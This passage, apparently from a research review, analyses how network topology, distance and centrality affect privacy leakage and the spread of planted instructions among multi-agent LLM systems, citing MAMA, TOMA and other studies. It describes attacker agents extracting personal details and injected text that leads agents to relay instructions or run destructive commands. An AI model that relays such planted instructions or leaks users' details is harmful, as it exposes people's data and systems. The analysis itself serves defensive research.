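With the first two models, the mesh leaked most and the chain least. With the two GPT models, leakage was low in every network, and their ranking by leakage is unreliable. The tree leaked most with GPT-4o mini.

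These averages count each kind of placement once, however often it occurs. In a star of six agents, most pairs consist of two outer agents, which leak less to each other than to the centre. If the attacker and the target were equally likely to be anywhere, Llama's average would fall to 18.0% in the star and rise to 19.2% in the ring, which would put the ring above the star instead of below it.

### Distance explains most of the differences between topologies

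The results for individual target-attacker pairs show why the mesh leaks so much. The next table averages the six-agent Llama results over the pairs tested at each shortest distance between target and attacker.

| Steps | Chain | Tree | Ring | Star | Star with outer ring | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 26.0% | 29.5% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 12.8% | 14.7% | – |
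| 3 | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.1% | – | – | – |
| 4 | 2.9% | 4.7% | – | – | – | – |
| 5 | 1.3% | – | – | – | – | – |

Agents next to each other leaked about as much in a chain as in a full mesh, but the mesh's average was higher because all its agents are one step apart. With this model, each additional step roughly halved the leakage, regardless of topology.

Distance gave less protection with DeepSeek-V3.1. In the chain, it leaked an average of 13.7% at one step, 13.4% at two and 6.4% at five. GPT-4o leaked 5.5% at one step and 1.0% or less at every greater distance. A builder can't rely on a fixed amount of protection per step, because the protection depends on how readily the agents in between repeat what they read.

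This also explains most of the contrast with TOMA. TOMA's planted text gives every agent on the route a reason to pass the text on, whereas MAMA's intermediate agents have no particular reason to repeat someone's date of birth. In a small test by Qiao and colleagues, one agent revealed a secret in a group chat and the other two did not repeat it. If an attacker could also plant instructions to forward private details, distance would probably protect those details less than the MAMA figures suggest.

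### Central agents and spare paths

Liu and colleagues conclude that a central position increases leakage, but their results provide little evidence that centrality matters apart from distance. With Llama, a six-agent star leaked 30.8% when the target was at the centre, 26.0% when the attacker was there, and 12.8% when both were on the outside. However, the agent at the centre is one step from every other agent, and adjacent agents in other topologies leaked about as much. With DeepSeek, all three placements in the star leaked between 16% and 17%.

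Centrality matters more to an attacker who needs to influence the group. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested an attacker among six agents, using six families of models. After ten rounds, the attack had succeeded 65% of the time with the attacker at the centre of a star, 33% in a full mesh and 24% with the attacker on the outside of a star. Distance can't explain the gap between the first two rates, because the attacker is one step from every other agent in both arrangements. As in *NetSafe*, the explanation is probably the influence of honest peers, since agents in the mesh also hear from each other, while the outer agents in this star hear only from the attacker.

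Comparing the ring with the chain tests the effect of a second path. Two agents on opposite sides of a six-agent ring have two separate three-step paths between them, while agents three steps apart in a chain have only one. Leakage was higher in the ring for all four models, but always by less than three percentage points (for Llama, for example, it was 6.1% in the ring and 4.9% in the chain). Results varied about as much between repeated runs, so the second path may help the attacker a little, but the effect is too small to measure well here.

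Extra paths can also make a false claim more convincing. In their later version, Liang and colleagues tested GPT Researcher, an application that searches for sources and writes reports. Planted material influenced it in nine of ten scenarios. In one scenario, several sources repeated the same false claim, so parallel searches seemed to confirm one another.

### Protection over several rounds

In MAMA, most leakage occurred in the first two or three rounds, and the total changed little after round four. Information can move only one step per round, so details from one end of a six-agent chain can't reach the other end before round five. Even after ten rounds, Llama had leaked only 1.3% over that distance, so the protection from distance mostly lasted that long.

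The levelling-off is less certain for distant agents than for near ones. The published curves combine all placements, and nearby pairs account for most of the leaks, so a slow rise at long distances could be hidden in them. The main measure may also miss some leaks because it counts only what is in the attacker's final message, not a detail the attacker learned in round three but left out in round ten.

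Agents with permanent memory or repeated tasks might leak more over time. MAMA's agents kept short notes and discussed one question, so information that no agent repeated soon disappeared. TOMA's model instead assumes that contamination never falls. If a clean agent keeps hearing from one contaminated agent and three clean ones, its modeled contamination rises from 0.14 after one round to 0.54 after five. TOMA's main results give attack success by topology but not by round, so they don't show whether real agents behave this way.

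### What leaked, and what the last agent could do

With Llama, dates and times leaked most, followed by locations, contact and network details, and organisations' reference numbers. Names leaked much less, and regulated identifiers, such as Social Security and credit card numbers, hardly leaked. This order was the same in every topology. Liu and colleagues suggest that models repeat dates and places as ordinary context but have learned to protect obvious identifiers.

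That protection is limited because dates and places can identify someone when combined. OMNI-LEAK also extracted Social Security numbers from agents whose job was to read and send data, so a detail's apparent sensitivity may matter less when an agent treats revealing it as part of its task.

The last agent's privileges determine what a successful attack can do, regardless of that agent's distance from the attacker. In TOMA, attacks that ended in a destructive command succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 61% for those that ended in a visit to an irrelevant page. About half of that difference arose at the edge agent, which passed on harmful instructions slightly less often. The rest may be due to either the target agent or the instruction, since both changed between the two attacks. Either way, being able to run commands gave an agent little protection against instructions to misuse that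 ability.

Moving an agent that can delete files further from the attacker leaves most of the danger when the attacker's text is written so that other agents relay it. Removing the agent's permission to delete files would prevent that harm at any distance.

### From six agents to a thousand

Both studies used small networks, with four to six agents in MAMA and up to ten in TOMA. Extending their results to larger networks depends heavily on the assumed loss per step. Something that survives each step 94% of the time has a 29% chance of surviving twenty further steps. That chance falls to about 2% at DeepSeek's rate in MAMA (about 83% per step) and to roughly one in a million at Llama's (about one half).

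Few large systems would have such long routes. Any two agents in a star are at most two steps apart, however many agents it has. In a balanced binary tree of 1,023 agents, the longest route is 18 steps, but an agent is only one step from its parent. Adding a single link or shared folder can also make a long route short.

The number of alternative routes grows much faster. In a full mesh of six agents, 65 routes connect any two agents without visiting any agent twice. With ten agents, there are 109,601. The ring's second path had a small effect, but that is weak evidence of what happens when agents use thousands of routes at once.

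Larger networks leaked slightly less in MAMA, which Liu and colleagues interpret as agents checking one another. Distance is a simpler explanation for part of the drop. In the ring, Llama's average leakage fell from 24.4% with four agents to 17.0% with six, but leakage between neighbours hardly changed (30.1% and 29.5%). Most of the fall came from the six-agent average including a pair three steps apart. In the mesh, where adding agents doesn't change the distance between them, leakage fell with Llama but rose with DeepSeek.
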